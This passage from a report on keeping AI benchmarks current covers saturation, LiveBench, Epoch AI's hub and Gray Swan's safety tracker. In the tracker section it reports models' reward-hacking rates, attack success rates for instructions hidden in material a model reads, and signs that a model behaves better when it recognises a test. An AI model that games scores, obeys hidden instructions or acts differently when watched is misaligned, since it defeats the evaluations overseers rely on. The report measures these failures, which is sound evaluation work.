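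Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing tests were also highly saturated, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests this is because good writing partly depends on the reader's taste, which isn't stated in the prompt. Inconsistent marking could produce the same pattern. In either case, a maintainer can't fix a saturated writing test just by making the questions harder.

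### Three batteries in use

LiveBench, Epoch AI's benchmark hub and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker keep different things fixed.

| | LiveBench | Epoch AI's hub | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Six areas, including mathematics, coding and language | Ability on many separate benchmarks | Cheating, vulnerability to hidden instructions and other safety problems |
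| What stays the same | The six areas and automatic scoring | The settings for tests that Epoch AI runs | The 25 cheating scenarios used to compare models at launch |
| What changes | About a sixth of the questions in each update | The list of benchmarks, as harder ones appear | The models |
| Who pays | The company Abacus.AI is the sponsor | Mostly philanthropic grants and donations | Gray Swan |

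White and colleagues designed LiveBench around recent material. In one task, they add spelling mistakes to the summary of a new research paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The correct answer is the original text, so a program can mark the model's response. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, aim to renew the whole benchmark about every six months, and withhold new questions for a month. They tested 40 models for the paper, and the best, o1-preview, scored 64.7 per cent.

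New questions make it harder for a model to memorise answers, but a model that has practised correcting spelling mistakes in old papers will probably also do well at correcting them in new papers. The top scores on LiveBench have also moved closer together despite the updates.

Running an old edition on a new model makes comparisons with earlier models more consistent, but it increases the risk of contamination because the questions have been public for longer. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a separate version of the benchmark's software, lets users choose an edition by its release date, although its maintainers warn that future updates could break the scoring code.

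Epoch AI's hub keeps whole benchmarks and adds harder ones when the existing ones saturate. When its team saw that models were close to mastering MATH Level 5, a difficult set of mathematics problems, it added problems modelled on a harder competition. For most of the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI publishes the models' full answers so that outsiders can check the scoring. It makes visitors pass a test that blocks automated programs, to keep the answers out of training data. For FrontierMath, it shows the models' work on only ten public problems. It protects the other problems by keeping them secret, but this means outsiders can't check how it scored the models' answers to them.

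#### A battery for cheating

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task.

| Model | Cheating rate over 25 scenarios |
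|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to depend on a few scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, a model with a rate of 62.8 per cent must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. The difference between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent is less reliable, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4 per cent. Repeating each scenario many times would not solve this problem, because repeats of one scenario, like variants of one question, do not count as separate tests.

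A model can also do well on one part of the tracker and badly on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest to mislead with instructions hidden in the material they were reading. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Argon and 2.5 per cent against Carbon, compared with 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. It also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, which Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* counts among the 17. Nvidia therefore helped write tests in a field where it also makes models, although its poor result on hidden instructions does not suggest that it benefited.

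Unlike most tests of ability, the tracker would still be worth rerunning on the same scenarios if every model's cheating rate were at or near zero, because a later model could get worse. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's target rate as "very close to 0%". The target is this low because agents often have opportunities to cheat in ordinary work. With 1,000 opportunities a day, a model that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time would still cheat about eight times a day.

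But a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent in testing could therefore be lower than its rate in real use. Gray Swan could check for this by comparing the scenarios with records of ordinary work, if companies would share them.

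Cheating rates from different sets of tests are not comparable. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, 11 per cent, and the next lowest was 39 per cent. The same version of Claude had a rate of 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's tests. One test may offer more tempting opportunities to cheat, so the difference need not mean that either is wrong. A reader who compared one model's rate on CheatBench with another's in Gray Swan's tests could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

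### When developers aim at the battery

Developers have a reason to train their models for a widely read set of tests. A model trained not to cheat in 25 published scenarios may still cheat in others. Keeping questions secret helps until the team sends them to a model on a company's own servers. The team should then treat those questions as exposed, and it can replace the anchor questions a few at a time.

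If a battery covers a broad and useful set of tasks, a developer who trains for it and improves on all of them has probably made a better product. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that maintainers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test, so they don't keep reporting tiny differences between models that have all mastered it.

### When old models are no longer available

New questions are most useful if teams can test old models on them too, but developers withdraw old models. By 2025 they had discontinued more than half of the models that medical studies had compared with human experts. Once a model is withdrawn, a team can rescore its saved answers under a new rule but can't test it on new questions.

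A team can prepare for this by drafting the next edition early. If a developer announces that it will withdraw model A in two months, the team can run A on a draft of the second edition before then. The results would link the two editions directly and help the team check whether the anchors have leaked. A team that waits until the second edition is finished may have only the anchors to link them.

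Downloadable models are a more permanent solution, since anyone with a copy can keep running them. A team could choose ten, from weak to strong, and test all of them on every edition of the tests. Downloadable models help less at the top of the scale if the strongest models are available only on companies' servers.

Maintainers sometimes remove old models themselves. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that on 8 July 2026 Google archived six of the models on Android Bench, including Claude Opus 4.6, added new ones, and moved the benchmark to different testing software. To keep the old scores comparable, Google would have to run at least some of the archived models on the new software and measure any difference.

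LiveBench limits its list to 40 or 50 models, usually about two versions from each family, to save money. This is reasonable for people choosing a model, but someone studying progress also needs the older results. Maintainers can keep those results, recording the benchmark edition and settings used, without paying to retest every old model.

### The cost of upkeep

White and colleagues plan to test 50 models on 200 new questions each month, which requires 10,000 answers instead of the 50,000 needed to run all 1,000 questions. Many of LiveBench's tasks also take little work to renew, because a program can turn new papers or news articles into questions.

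A false-belief battery needs more human work. If 20 people answered each of the 300 new stories in all four variants, and each answer took a minute, an edition would need 400 hours of work. The team could cut this to 100 hours by giving each person only one variant of a story and having five people answer each variant, but the human baseline would be less precise.

This work needs funding every year, even when it produces no surprising result to publish. Sponsors, charities and the testing companies now pay for the three batteries above. But a sponsor may lose interest, a charity's grant may end, and a company that sells safety services may benefit from alarming results. Publishing the method and as many of the answers as possible lets others check the work and take it over if the money runs out.

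### What a battery can keep current

How much a new run can settle depends on the claim.

| Claim | Is rerunning the battery enough? |
|---|---|
| The newest model still fails stories with transparent containers | Yes, if the battery includes enough of them |
| The best models have become more robust to changes in names and numbers | Yes, if the editions are properly linked |
| No language model can do this task | One reliable success refutes it, but repeated failures can't prove it |
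| A model almost never exceeds its authority | Only if the battery is large enough to catch rare failures |
| People get better medical advice with this chatbot | No, this needs a study with people |
| A model works out beliefs in the same way as people do | No, this needs a study of how it produces its answers |
| Models have developed a new ability or weakness | No, unless someone has already written a test for it |

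Researchers could turn the retest of 50 widely cited behaviours into a standing set of tests for published failures. If they reran it on every major release, readers could look up whether a failure reported in 2023 still occurred. Researchers would also need to add variants of the original prompts.

A new study can lead to new tests for a standing set. If researchers find that models give bad advice when patients leave out important symptoms, they can write a broad set of such cases and have doctors agree on the right responses. Other teams can then run these cases on every new model to see whether it asks for the missing information. Finding out whether patients understand and follow the advice would still require another trial.
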